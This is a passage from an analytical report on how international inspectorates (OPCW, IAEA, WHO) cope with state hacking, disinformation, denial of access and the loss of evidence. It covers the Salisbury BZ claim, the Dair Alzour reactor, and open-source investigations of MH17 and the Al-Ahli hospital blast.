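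The public evidence comes mainly from three allied governments. The OPCW (2018) said that Dutch officials had briefed it, thanked the Netherlands, and said it took the security of its networks very seriously. The evidence is still strong, because the Dutch seized equipment containing data that matched earlier events. One device had connected to the Wi-Fi of a hotel in Lausanne, Switzerland, in September 2016, on the dates when hackers broke into the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official staying there.

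The officers' purpose is less certain. They were too late to learn the main Salisbury result early, since the OPCW had finished its report the day before the Dutch stopped them. They may have wanted details that the OPCW would not release. McLeish's *The Skripal case* recounts that Russia had formally asked at the beginning of April for the names of the team's leader and of the laboratories, and that the OPCW had refused. The officers may instead have been targeting the Douma investigation, because the OPCW was about to send inspectors there. Lasting access to its network could have let Russia follow that investigation for months and perhaps identify witnesses. A British official told PoliticsHome that it was hard to know the full intent because the operation had failed.

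### The claim that Spiez had found BZ

On 14 April the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told a foreign-policy assembly in Moscow that he had confidential results from Spiez. He said the Salisbury samples contained BZ, a chemical that temporarily incapacitates people, and a precursor used to make it. He added that the United States, Britain and other NATO countries had possessed BZ, while the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it. According to DW, he acknowledged that Spiez had also found A-234, one of the Soviet-developed nerve agents known as novichoks, but called its presence strange because it evaporates easily and some time had passed.

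The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, answered four days later in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). The precursor, known as 3Q, was in a control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared. Two designated laboratories had found it there and reported it. In the Salisbury samples, the laboratories had identified only the chemical that Britain had named.

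Slides by Atas show that the OPCW recodes its samples before distributing them, and that a designated laboratory receives two test samples, a blank and a control, along with the real one. The blank is similar material without the chemicals of interest. If the laboratory finds one of them in the blank, its glassware or reagents may be contaminated. The control contains a chemical that the sender added on purpose. If the laboratory misses it, its report that the real sample is clean is not reliable.

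Finding 3Q was therefore a sign that the laboratories were working properly. An unrelated chemical is also a sensible control, because any that leaked into the real sample would be easy to tell apart from the suspected poison. The laboratories have good reason to report exactly what each container holds. *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Blum and Mamidanna, 2014) explains that a laboratory fails its regular proficiency test and loses its designation if it reports a chemical that is not there. Marc-Michael Blum later led the OPCW's team in Salisbury.

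Lavrov correctly said that laboratories had reported a BZ precursor, which the public summary had not mentioned. Britain's envoy said that Russia must be either hacking laboratories or inventing things, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Lavrov's knowledge of the precursor does not prove a theft, because Russia could have learned of it from the OPCW's full report. That report included the result for the control sample, and the OPCW had sent it to member states, including Russia, at Britain's request. Lavrov claimed to be quoting Spiez directly, but the Swiss delegation said that a report from its laboratory would not have used such language.

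If Lavrov's staff had read the full report, they should have seen which sample the precursor came from, and leaving that out was deceptive. If they had only part of a laboratory's results, they might have made an honest mistake. Neither explanation makes the claim about Salisbury true. According to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*, he was also wrong about Soviet history, because the Soviet Union had its own variant of BZ, called Substance 78.

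On 30 June two people were poisoned in Amesbury, near Salisbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. OPCW inspectors sampled a small bottle that the police had found, and designated laboratories identified the same nerve agent as in Salisbury, at a concentration of 97–98%.

### Why the answer took four days

Spiez could not explain the mistake because its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying that it had worked on the case, its spokesman said in a statement quoted by TASS. According to Tsoy, the laboratory wrote on Twitter on the day of Lavrov's speech that only the OPCW could comment, and that it had no doubt Britain's laboratory had identified a novichok. The post supported the British finding but did not explain where the BZ had come from.

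The OPCW keeps the laboratories' names secret to protect their independence, since a government that knows which laboratory is testing a sample can put pressure on it. It also withholds the laboratories' full reports from member states, because the contents might identify them. The OPCW's staff also do not publicly answer statements by member states, even critical ones, and this policy prevented a quick reply. Üzümcü defended the policy on 18 April, saying that public arguments with members were not in the organisation's interest.

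That policy is sensible for political quarrels but works badly when a minister misdescribes a laboratory test. On 14 April the OPCW could have explained, without naming a laboratory or discussing a result, that it sends its laboratories control samples containing unrelated chemicals. Journalists could then have included the explanation in their first reports. Better still, the OPCW could have explained its use of controls when it published the summary two days earlier.

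The secrecy about Spiez did not last. The Swiss foreign ministry had all but identified the laboratory in March, according to The Trench, and in October the US Department of Justice wrote that Spiez had been analysing the poison from the British case. The laboratory's head, Marc Cadisch, later said that Russia had put "unprecedented pressure" on it through false statements and spying, according to tvsvizzera.it's *Russia accused of pressuring Swiss laboratory*. Lavrov had used the laboratory's chemical analysis to point to NATO countries, but Cadisch said that Spiez would never state who had made or used a poison, according to Swissinfo.

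### What the campaigns are for

A government may want to learn an inspection body's findings early to prepare a reply. It may also want to discredit the people who produce them, obscure the findings with rival accounts, or persuade the public before a report appears. A single stolen file can serve more than one of these aims.

The clearest example of an attempt to discredit investigators comes from sport. In July 2016 an investigator for the World Anti-Doping Agency reported that Russia had systematically subverted drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics. The American indictment alleges that GRU officers then travelled to Rio de Janeiro during the Olympic season and used an official's stolen password to reach athletes' medical records. From 12 September a supposed group of activist hackers, "Fancy Bears' Hack Team", published private information on about 250 athletes from almost 30 countries.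 Much of it concerned medical exemptions that let athletes take otherwise banned substances. A legitimate exemption can look like favouritism or cheating when it is published without explanation.

The indictment also alleges that the hackers altered some documents before releasing them. A few altered pages among hundreds of real ones are dangerous for an inspectorate because it can't call the whole leak a forgery, and it may have to publish the confidential originals to show what was changed. If the officers in The Hague had succeeded, the OPCW might have had to decide whether to publish witness statements or laboratory reports to show that leaked versions had been altered.

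A state can flood the record with competing accounts without stealing anything. By 4 April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, Britain had counted more than 24 contradictory Russian accounts of it. Suppose a reader gives each of 24 incompatible stories a 2% chance of being true. Those chances add up to 48%, leaving at most 52% for the official explanation. The reader is wrong to treat the number of stories as evidence, because one ministry or television channel can produce as many as it likes.

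Russia tried to establish its account of the Douma attack before inspectors could report. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Maria Zakharova, Moscow, April 19, 2018* (2018) included an item whose heading described it as evidence that the chemical attack had been faked, two days before inspectors first entered the town. People who had already accepted the Russian account had a reason to distrust any report that contradicted it.

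The attempt to hack WHO in 2020 is harder to classify because nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Around 13 March, two days after WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic, hackers activated a website that imitated the agency's internal email system. Alexander Urbelis, a lawyer and security expert who tracks suspicious web addresses, noticed the site and alerted Reuters. WHO's head of information security, Flavio Aggio, said that the attempt had failed and that attacks on the agency had more than doubled, according to Dawn's *Elite hackers target WHO as coronavirus cyberattacks spike* (2020).

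Two other people told Reuters they suspected DarkHotel, a group that has carried out cyber-espionage since at least 2007 (quoted in Boing Boing, 2020). This is much weaker evidence than the Dutch had, with no captured equipment or named officers. Staff passwords might have given a spy access to what governments told WHO in private. But ordinary criminals were also exploiting the agency's name. The South China Morning Post's *Hackers target WHO as coronavirus cyberattacks soar twofold* reports that the agency had warned the previous month of hackers posing as WHO to steal money from the public.

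### Whether they work

American prosecutors say the anti-doping hackers corresponded with about 186 reporters. McLeish reports that Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, found that the Russian channel RT had broken impartiality rules in seven programmes between 17 March and 26 April 2018, some of which carried competing accounts of the Salisbury poisoning. Neither figure shows whether readers or viewers changed their minds, which is harder to measure than a campaign's output.

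Votes at the OPCW suggest that Russia won over few governments. On 4 April, its proposal for a joint British and Russian inquiry received six votes. That was before Lavrov's speech, so the vote can't show whether the BZ claim persuaded anyone. In June, after the claim, Russia also lost the vote on letting the OPCW name perpetrators. Governments were weighing Syria and their alliances, among other things, so that vote is a poor measure of how far any single story persuaded them.

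The campaign may have done more to divide the OPCW's members than to persuade them. The UN General Assembly normally adopts its annual resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus. In December 2018 it voted instead, 152 to seven with 22 abstentions. Brazil's delegate had complained that autumn that the culture of consensus was being weakened. But the dispute over the new powers would have divided members even without false stories about Salisbury.

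To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign people to read Lavrov's claim alone, the claim with the OPCW's reply, or neither, and then ask how much they trust the laboratories. Giving a fourth group the reply four days after the claim would test whether the OPCW's delay mattered.

### Telling disinformation from criticism

On 13 April, the day before Lavrov's speech, Russia's delegation also correctly told the OSCE (2018), a European security organisation, that the OPCW's published summary on Salisbury did not contain the word "novichok" or mention Russia. Britain had no right to present the summary as proof of Russian guilt. However, the delegation also said that the summary established only the use of a very pure nerve agent. This left out the summary's sentence confirming Britain's identification of the chemical, which Britain had already publicly called a novichok.

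Igor Rybalchenko, a Russian defence ministry scientist, also argued that any modern laboratory with the right equipment and staff could make novichoks, so the chemical alone could not identify Russia as the source. The OPCW's results did not contradict him, and the near absence of impurities left fewer chemical clues to where the agent was made. Britain had to rely on other evidence against Russia, such as the police investigation that led to charges against two Russians in September. Its delegation had by then called the rival accounts "shameless" and "preposterous". Those words fit many of the accounts but did not address Rybalchenko's argument, which deserved an answer.

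The critic's motive is a poor test of whether a criticism is legitimate. Iran had an obvious interest in attacking the IAEA in 2025, but its complaint about the emphasis of the agency's report had some merit. A better test is whether the critic makes a claim that others can check, represents the evidence fairly, and drops the claim when someone shows it to be wrong. By this test, a journalist who repeated the BZ story on 14 April may have been misled, but someone who repeated it after 18 April without mentioning the control sample was either spreading disinformation or had failed to check.

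An inspectorate that treats honest criticism as an enemy campaign loses the chance to correct its mistakes. Its staff may also conclude that raising doubts internally will make them look disloyal, and go to a journalist instead. After the Douma leaks, the OPCW dealt with breaches of confidentiality by two inspectors three years before it answered their technical objections in detail. Because Russia was exploiting those objections, the OPCW had a reason to answer them sooner.

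## Host-state consent, delay and the loss of evidence

A government that fears an inspection can keep the inspectors out, or delay their entry until much of the evidence has gone. How easily it can do either depends partly on the rules of entry, which vary widely between inspection bodies.

### Who can refuse an inspection

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection when routine visits and a state's own explanations are not enough. Under the standard wording, which appears in East Germany's safeguards agreement (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1972), the agency gives notice "as promptly as possible" after consulting the government, so the suspected state learns of the inspection before anyone sets a date. The OPCW's equivalent is the challenge inspection, in which one member demands a search of any place in another member's territory.

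| Procedure | Notice | Who can refuse | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA routine inspection | 24 hours or one week, depending on the facility | Nobody, though the state can object to individual inspectors | Most of the agency's 3,000 or so verification activities a year |
| IAEA complementary access | 24 hours, or two hours at a site already under inspection | Nobody, once an Additional Protocol is in force | More than 100 a year |
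| IAEA special inspection | As soon as possible after consultation | In practice the state, though the Board can declare access urgent and essential | Romania in 1992; North Korea refused one in 1993 |
| OPCW challenge inspection | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry | Only the Executive Council, by a three-quarters vote | Never |
| OPCW investigation of alleged use | Team can deploy within 24 hours | Nobody, if another member uses the challenge procedure; otherwise the affected state makes the request | Never in its formal version; ad hoc missions to Syria since 2014 |
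| Secretary-General's Mechanism | None fixed | The host state | Three countries under the current guidelines |
| WHO outbreak visit | None; the state has 24 hours to answer WHO's questions | The host state | Frequent, always by agreement |

"Nobody" in the third column describes the law, but in practice a government willing to break its agreement can refuse entry to inspectors, who are unarmed. North Korea refused in 1993, when the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites, and then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Romania's special inspection went ahead because a new government wanted the agency to investigate the nuclear work of the overthrown one.

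The International Peace Institute (2017) put the deployment time for the OPCW's formal investigation of alleged use at under 24 hours. For Syria, however, the Director-General instead created the Fact-Finding Mission under his general authority and agreed its terms with the Syrian government. This gave the government more influence over the inspectors' movements than the treaty's procedure would have.

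### Why no one has demanded a challenge inspection

The OPCW had carried out more than 5,500 inspections by June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society. None was a challenge inspection, and there has been none since, even though the procedure is hard to block. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. Stopping an inspection takes the votes of 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members, far more than Russia or any other patron controls.

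The burden falls mainly on the accuser. It has to name the place, which may reveal how its intelligence services found it. The accused state can argue about the perimeter and cover sensitive equipment. It also has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive before it must let them into the area they asked for, which is long enough to remove a few drums of chemicals. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state gains a clean report and the accuser looks careless or malicious. The accused state may also demand an inspection of the accuser's own chemical plants.

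A powerful patron removes most of the reward for taking these risks. Russia could not have stopped a challenge inspection in Syria, but it could have vetoed any punishment proposed in the Security Council afterwards. This helps explain why, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues observed, formal challenges go unused when a great power backs the suspect. It does not explain every case. For years the United States accused Iran of violating the Convention but did not request an inspection, even though Iran had no protector as committed as Syria's. The long disuse is now itself an obstacle, because the first request would look extraordinarily hostile.

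Members also have milder options. They can ask the Executive Council to clarify a suspicious situation and, if their doubts remain after 60 days, request a special session of all members. In October 2021, 45 members formally questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied with its own questions, and no member asked to search a Russian laboratory.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the attack on Douma instead of launching airstrikes. The argument has some force as a case for waiting, but it is weaker as a case for getting inspectors to the scene sooner, because a challenge team would have faced the same security problems as the Fact-Finding Mission. Syria had already invited that mission, but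 security arrangements on the ground delayed its visit, and gunmen fired on a UN security team in Douma on 17 April.

### From the event to the first visit

The delays in the cases so far range from five days to more than a year, and two teams never arrived:

| Case | Event or accusation | First access | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta | 21 August 2013 | 26 August 2013 | 5 |
| Ukraine, dirty bomb | 24 October 2022 | By 31 October 2022 | 7 at most |
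| Douma | 7 April 2018 | 21 April 2018 | 14 |
| Iraq, resolution 1441 | 8 November 2002 | 27 November 2002 | 19 |
| Wuhan, WHO's local staff | 31 December 2019 | 20 January 2020 | 20 |
| Dair Alzour, Syria | September 2007 | June 2008 | About 290 |
| Wuhan, international team | 31 December 2019 | 14 January 2021 | 380 |
| Khan al-Assal | 19 March 2013 | Never | – |
| Khan Sheikhoun | 4 April 2017 | Never | – |

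Distance explains almost none of the difference in how quickly inspectors arrived. They reached Ukraine quickly because the accused government wanted the inspection, and Ghouta because a team happened to be staying nearby. A government can also request an inspection and then prevent it by haggling over the terms, as Syria's did at Khan al-Assal.

Khan Sheikhoun was in rebel territory, so the Syrian government's permission would not have been enough to get inspectors there safely. TRT World reported that the OPCW's Director-General decided not to attempt a visit. The Fact-Finding Mission relied on witnesses and samples instead, and concluded that people had been exposed to sarin or a sarin-like substance. The attack had injured at least 550 people, so there were many survivors to interview and test.

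### How fast evidence disappears

Many chemical traces shrink by roughly the same proportion in each equal period of time. If T is the half-life, the time in which half of a substance disappears, the amount left after time t is

N(t) = N₀ × (½)^(t/T),

where N₀ is the starting amount. Take an invented half-life of five days. Half remains after five days, which was the delay at Ghouta, and about 14% after 14 days, the delay at Douma.

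A laboratory can detect a chemical trace only while the amount left is above its detection limit. A trace with a half-life of five days that starts at 100 times that limit stays detectable for 5 × log₂(100), or about 33 days. An instrument ten times more sensitive adds only about 17 days, so better equipment cannot make up for a delay of many months. Real traces disappear less regularly than the formula predicts. Sarin evaporates quickly from warm pavement but can last much longer inside a warhead or deep in soil.

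Water breaks sarin down into isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which is fairly specific to sarin. That compound then slowly turns into methylphosphonic acid, which several nerve agents leave behind. An inspector who arrives late may therefore be able to show that someone used a nerve agent, but not which one. Both compounds can last for years in favourable soil. In 1992, human rights investigators took samples from bomb craters at Birjinni, a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had attacked in August 1988, and a British laboratory found both in them.

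Sarin can be detected for a shorter time in the body. Its first breakdown product mostly leaves in urine within a week or two, while sarin bound to blood proteins can remain detectable for several weeks. This fits the results from the soldiers at Jobar, since sarin showed up in fewer of the blood samples that the UN team took a month later.

Chlorine gas is gone within hours. Its simplest product is chloride, which is also in table salt and so doesn't prove that chlorine gas was used. Investigators therefore have to look for rarer compounds that form when the gas reacts with wood or concrete, as they did in Douma. Uranium lasts far longer. Its main isotope has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so even a particle too small to see will outlast any delay in inspection, although rain and bulldozers can bury or scatter it.

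Digital records are lost all at once rather than gradually. If a server deletes its logs after 30 days, the full record of an event stays readable until then, but an investigator who arrives a day late will find none of it. A prompt order to stop the deletion can preserve the whole record even if the investigator comes much later.

### The bombed reactor at Dair Alzour

In September 2007, Israel bombed a large building at Dair Alzour, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), Syrian crews removed much of the equipment, covering parts of the ruin as they worked, and demolished and buried the rest within seven weeks. The agency regretted that no one had given it the relevant information in time and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

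Inspectors visited once, in June 2008. Their samples contained graphite, stainless steel and many particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said that the building had been connected with missiles and that the uranium came from the Israeli weapons. The IAEA thought the weapons were an unlikely source, given the shape and distribution of the particles. The graphite particles were too small to show whether the graphite was pure enough for a reactor.

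The water pumps were harder to reconcile with Syria's explanation. Syria said that these pumps, on the river, supplied a civilian water-treatment plant five kilometres away. Satellite images showed that before the bombing they were connected to the destroyed building, with a pipe leading back to the river. Syria connected them to the plant only after the bombing. Syria had also argued that the area had too little electricity for a reactor, but inspectors found buried high-voltage equipment and saw all the pumps running.

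For years afterwards, Syria refused the IAEA's requests to return, to examine the debris, or to visit three other locations that might be related. It claimed that it had no further obligations to the agency because the sites were military, although its safeguards agreement had no exemption for military sites. The IAEA could have demanded a special inspection but never formally did. If Syria had refused one, as North Korea had, the power to demand them might have looked worthless, and most of the building was already gone.

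In May 2011 the agency nevertheless judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor, based on the 2008 samples, the pumps and images of the ruin. It estimated that the reactor could produce at least 25 megawatts of heat. The Board declared Syria in non-compliance the next month. The agency could not determine what the three other locations were for.

Access began to improve before Assad fell. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024) records that his government let inspectors sample two of the three locations in June 2024, after Grossi met Assad. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025), the agency reported the following year that samples taken in 2024 contained uranium from human activity. By then the new government had promised unrestricted access.

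The largest discovery came after Syria wrote to the agency on 17 July 2026 about an undeclared site. Grossi said that inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach what was hidden there (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. By 29 August, excavation at Dair Alzour had uncovered cooling infrastructure consistent with a reactor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*). The agency also identified a plant that had made the fuel. On 9 September the Board ended the case with no votes against.

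The new government has an interest in exposing Assad's crimes, but it could hardly have faked tens of tonnes of reactor fuel. The find also matches what inspectors inferred 15 years earlier. Yet in its 2026 report the agency called the bombed building only "very likely" a reactor, according to Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*. Some of the evidence may be permanently lost. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Grossi thought it very possible that the old authorities had set off explosions at the site to hinder an investigation.

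The IAEA reached the right answer about the building despite Syria's obstruction, but the obstruction hid the fuel, which went uninspected through more than a decade of civil war. Although natural uranium cannot be used directly in a bomb, a government or armed group with a suitable reactor could have used it to make plutonium. A change of government, rather than any of the agency's legal powers, brought the material to light.

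### Evidence from outside the country

Inspectors who cannot enter can buy satellite images, interview people who have left, or accept samples that others bring out. Commercial images have the best chain of custody of these sources, because the seller keeps a dated archive and anyone can buy the same picture. Government images are harder to trust, since the inspectors may not know what the government left out or how it processed them. Satellite images also cannot show fuel rods inside a building. For Dair Alzour, the IAEA bought its own radar image and compared it with pictures that two member states had supplied. It found photographs of a reactor vessel released by one government "not inconsistent" with its own estimate of the dimensions, and used them with its other information to estimate that the core had 843 fuel channels.

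Refugees can describe what happened indoors, and the UN commission on Syria worked largely from such interviews while the government kept it out. But neighbours who fled together may have talked through the event many times, so five matching accounts may be worth little more than one. The interviews also leave out people who stayed behind and many who supported the other side. Investigators can partly correct for these problems by interviewing people separately and checking their accounts against evidence the witnesses could not have influenced, such as weather records or dated images.

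Samples carried across a border lose the most evidential value. A laboratory can prove that a bag of soil contains sarin, but not that the soil came from a particular crater or that nobody added the sarin on the way. Victims taken across the border provide better evidence because inspectors can watch samples being taken from their bodies. After the attack on Khan Sheikhoun, OPCW staff attended the autopsies of three victims in Turkey and saw the samples taken, so the chain of custody began with the bodies and did not rely on anyone's word about where the samples came from. The samples showed that the victims had absorbed sarin, but not where they had been exposed to it.

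The OPCW depended on opponents of the government for soil and other material from the site itself. The Syrian government also handed over samples that it said came from the town, and both sets contained sarin. Each side might have had a motive to tamper with its own samples, but it is hard to see why both would have added the same nerve agent.

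## Open-source investigators as partners and rivals

When a government keeps inspectors out, they have to piece events together from outside the country. Many journalists, researchers and volunteers routinely work this way, using videos, photographs, satellite images and databases that anyone can find or buy. This method is known as open-source investigation. These investigators need no mandate, so governments can't veto their work, but they also have no right to enter a country or to get a response to their findings.

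### Following one missile launcher

On 17 July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Pro-Russian separatists held much of the area. Pictures soon appeared online showing a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile launcher, on a lorry's trailer in separatist territory on the day of the crash. Bellingcat, a group that Eliot Higgins had founded that month, began to trace the launcher.

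Open-source investigators start by finding footage and checking that it is not old. They search using place names in local languages, then run a reverse image search for earlier copies of the same picture. One photograph of the lorry came from the magazine Paris Match, which confirmed that no better copy was available, according to Bellingcat (2015).

The next step is geolocation, which means matching buildings, poles and bends in the road with maps and satellite images. This placed the lorry on the H21 highway, heading east. Storyful, a company that verifies social media footage, made inquiries that put the time at about 11 a.m., and the shadows were consistent with that. Bellingcat's *MH17 The Open Source Evidence* (2015) used shadows to estimate that another photograph of the launcher was taken at around 12.30 p.m.

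A post of height h casts a shadow of length

L = h ÷ tan e,

where e is the sun's angle above the horizon. Length alone can't separate 11 a.m. from about 2 p.m., when the sun over eastern Ukraine is equally high in mid-July, so investigators also need the shadow's direction. At 12.30 the sun there is almost due south and its bearing changes by about 30 degrees an hour. Someone who misreads a shadow's direction by ten degrees will therefore be wrong by about 20 minutes.

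Bellingcat's *Is this the Launch Site of the Missile that Shot Down Flight* (2015) used the weather and the time of posting, three hours after the crash, to date a photograph of a white smoke trail, because shadows cannot distinguish 17 July from 16 July. The trail led to a field where, Higgins reported, satellite images showed a burnt or ploughed patch that had been absent on 16 July.

Investigators also match objects across images. Bellingcat compared dents and painted marks on the launcher with those on Buks filmed in a Russian military convoy the previous month. Two launchers might share one dent, but probably not a whole set of marks. Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists Buk* (2014) traced the vehicle to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade less than four months after the crash.

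Online posts can disappear, so GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, recommends saving a video immediately and in its original form. Many investigators also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the investigator saved, but not that it was genuine when they found it.

### Who pays for the work

Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can’t trust our eyes* names Bellingcat, Storyful and Forensic Architecture among the pioneers of visual investigation. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, began with European research grants. Newspapers and broadcasters later set up their own visual-investigation desks, which they fund from their general budgets.

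Donations, foundations, lotteries and intergovernmental organisations covered about two thirds of Bellingcat's operating costs, according to its *Annual Report 2021* (2022). Bellingcat's past funders include the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds. Declassified UK, a critic of the Endowment, reported that the Endowment had given more than £2.6 million to seven British media groups in five years. The Komisar Scoop's *Are Bellingcat and the OCCRP ‘Independent’ Media?* (2025) cites US government funding to question the independence of investigative groups more generally.

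Bellingcat's *Fundraising Policy* (2022) rules out funding from foundations that might use it to influence Bellingcat's findings. The *Fundraising and gift acceptance policy* (2025) commits Bellingcat to disclosing all funding sources, but generally not the names of individual donors, so outsiders cannot fully check for conflicts of interest.

A donor's interests could more easily affect which events an open-source group investigates than where it locates them, because landmarks are fixed and sceptics can repeat the geolocation. A group with mostly Western funding might publish a hundred sound investigations of Russian attacks and two of American ones, and readers who checked every one would still get a distorted picture of the world.

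### The Berkeley Protocol and official users

The field's best-known common standard is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote for investigators whose material might reach a court. It is guidance, and nobody enforces it. The protocol defines open-source information as anything a member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. This excludes information obtained by messaging a witness privately.

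The protocol divides the work into searching, deciding what is worth keeping, collecting it, preserving it, verifying it and analysing it. Investigators repeat these phases as new leads appear. They must document each phase because a court may call them to explain it. They should test several hypotheses and use more than one search engine, since results vary with the engine, the device and the user's history. Even a careful search misses what nobody filmed or posted. The protocol notes, for example, that women's more limited access to smartphones may reduce the evidence of sexual violence.

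Mehandru and Koenig explain in *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights* that journalists developed many open-source investigation methods, while courts have demanded stricter verification and a chain of custody. In August 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, that relied heavily on videos of executions from social media. Gunmen killed him in 2021, so the videos were never tested at trial.

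Inspectorates also use open-source material. The OPCW's Douma team began with news sites and blogs, and the IAEA bought satellite imagery of Dair Alzour. Open-source investigators differ on how closely to work with prosecutors. Bellingcat has a Justice and Accountability Unit, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Malachy Browne of the New York Times says in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations* that his team does not work directly with accountability bodies.

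### MH17: the official inquiry catches up

Police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine ran the criminal investigation into MH17. In September 2016 they announced that the missile had been fired from a field in separatist territory and that the launcher had come from Russia. In May 2018 they traced the launcher to Russia's 53rd Brigade, as Bellingcat had done three and a half years earlier. A Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence in November 2022 and acquitted a fourth.

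The official investigators were slower partly because they had to prove their case in court. They also had evidence that Bellingcat could not have collected from a computer, including missile parts, intercepted calls and protected witnesses. Dutch air-safety investigators found bow-tie-shaped warhead fragments in the wreckage and in a crew member's body. These fragments showed what type of warhead had exploded, which a photograph of a launcher on a road could not show.

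The two investigations disagreed on some points. Bellingcat gave the official team the names of soldiers it considered possible suspects or witnesses, but in February 2023 the team said it could not identify the launcher's crew well enough to prosecute anyone.

Bellingcat also made a mistake that others could catch because it had published its method. In May 2015 it accused Russia's defence ministry of doctoring satellite images, partly because of uneven compression in the files. Image forensics specialists objected that this test could not support the accusation. The next month Bellingcat compared the Russian images with a commercial satellite image from the same day, which was much better evidence.

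Russian officials often attacked the investigators. In 2016 the Kremlin's spokesman called Bellingcat's identity "unknown" and therefore suspect, The Moscow Times reported. It was more reasonable to criticize Ukraine's membership of the official team, since Ukraine was a party to the war and had its own Buk missiles. The best answer to that concern was the Dutch judges, who belonged to neither side.

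Public investigators can be slow. The day before the MH17 crash, the Ukrainian defence ministry's television channel showed footage of Buks in the field, which many people, especially in the Russian media, treated as evidence against Ukraine. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* reports that investigators took 19 months to establish where the footage was filmed.

### Al-Ahli: investigators disagree

At 6.59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, an explosion hit the grounds of Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City. Gaza's health ministry blamed an Israeli strike, and outlets including the New York Times and CNN cited the ministry in their first reports. Israel blamed a misfired Palestinian rocket. Protests spread across the Arab world, and within hours, before any investigator had published a finding, Jordan had cancelled a summit between President Biden and Arab leaders.

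Visual-investigation teams then contradicted one another. Several relied on a live broadcast of a rocket breaking up in the sky just before the explosion, but the New York Times concluded that the object was probably an unrelated missile that had exploded about two miles away. According to Columbia Journalism Review, some newsrooms had to amend their reports or apologise. JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes* (2023) records that Britain's Channel 4 found the damage did not look like the result of an airstrike exploding on the ground, but did not rule out a weapon that bursts in the air.

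Human Rights Watch (2023) took almost six weeks to conclude that an apparent rocket-propelled munition, of a kind Palestinian armed groups commonly use, caused the al-Ahli hospital blast. It called for further investigation to establish who launched the munition. An Israeli official complained that the organisation had taken more than a month to conclude "half-heartedly" what the world had known after two days, according to The National (2023). Some Palestinian organisations called the report premature because nobody had inspected the site, according to Middle East Eye's *Human Rights Watch calls for impartial investigation into al-Ahli hospital blast*.

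Forensic Architecture challenged an Israeli military spokesman's claim that a rocket's unburnt propellant did most of the damage at the hospital. The group tracked the 17 visible rockets in the salvo that Israel blamed and found that all had burned their fuel in flight. This is a good objection to the spokesman's explanation, but it does not show that Israel hit the hospital, and it cannot rule out a rocket that the cameras missed.

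A misfired Palestinian rocket is the more likely cause of the Al-Ahli hospital explosion, because Human Rights Watch found too little damage around the crater for a large air-dropped bomb or an artillery shell. The evidence is much weaker than for MH17. In that case, cameras had recorded the Buk missile launcher in daylight at several places over several hours, and a criminal investigation later tested the conclusions. At Al-Ahli, investigators had seconds of footage of a small object in the dark. Fragments of the munition might have settled the matter, but neither side released any, and no international inspectorate came to collect them.

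Even the death toll is unsettled. Gaza's health ministry counted 471 dead, while American intelligence put the figure at the low end of 100 to 300, according to Reuters' *Human Rights Watch says rocket misfire likely cause of deadly Gaza hospital* (2023). Human Rights Watch thought 471 deaths was out of proportion to the visible damage and unusually high compared with the 342 injured.

### Satellite companies and government requests

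Open-source investigators need no consent from the country they study, but they depend on the companies that sell satellite images, as the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed. That day a strike badly damaged a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, where Iran says 175 people died. According to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026), satellite images were key to showing that the attack had also hit the adjacent naval compound, and a preliminary assessment found that the United States was probably responsible. Browne's account of a recent strike in Iran, which appears to be the same one, adds that videos posted about half an hour apart placed the hits on the school and the military site in the same first wave.

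In early March the American company Planet Labs delayed new images of the region by four days, then by 14. Planet and its competitor Vantor, which both have US government contracts, said no government had ordered their restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On 5 April, after a US government request, Planet began withholding the images indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, quoted in *It probably will start a precedent*, thought this would affect the American public's understanding more than the battlefield.

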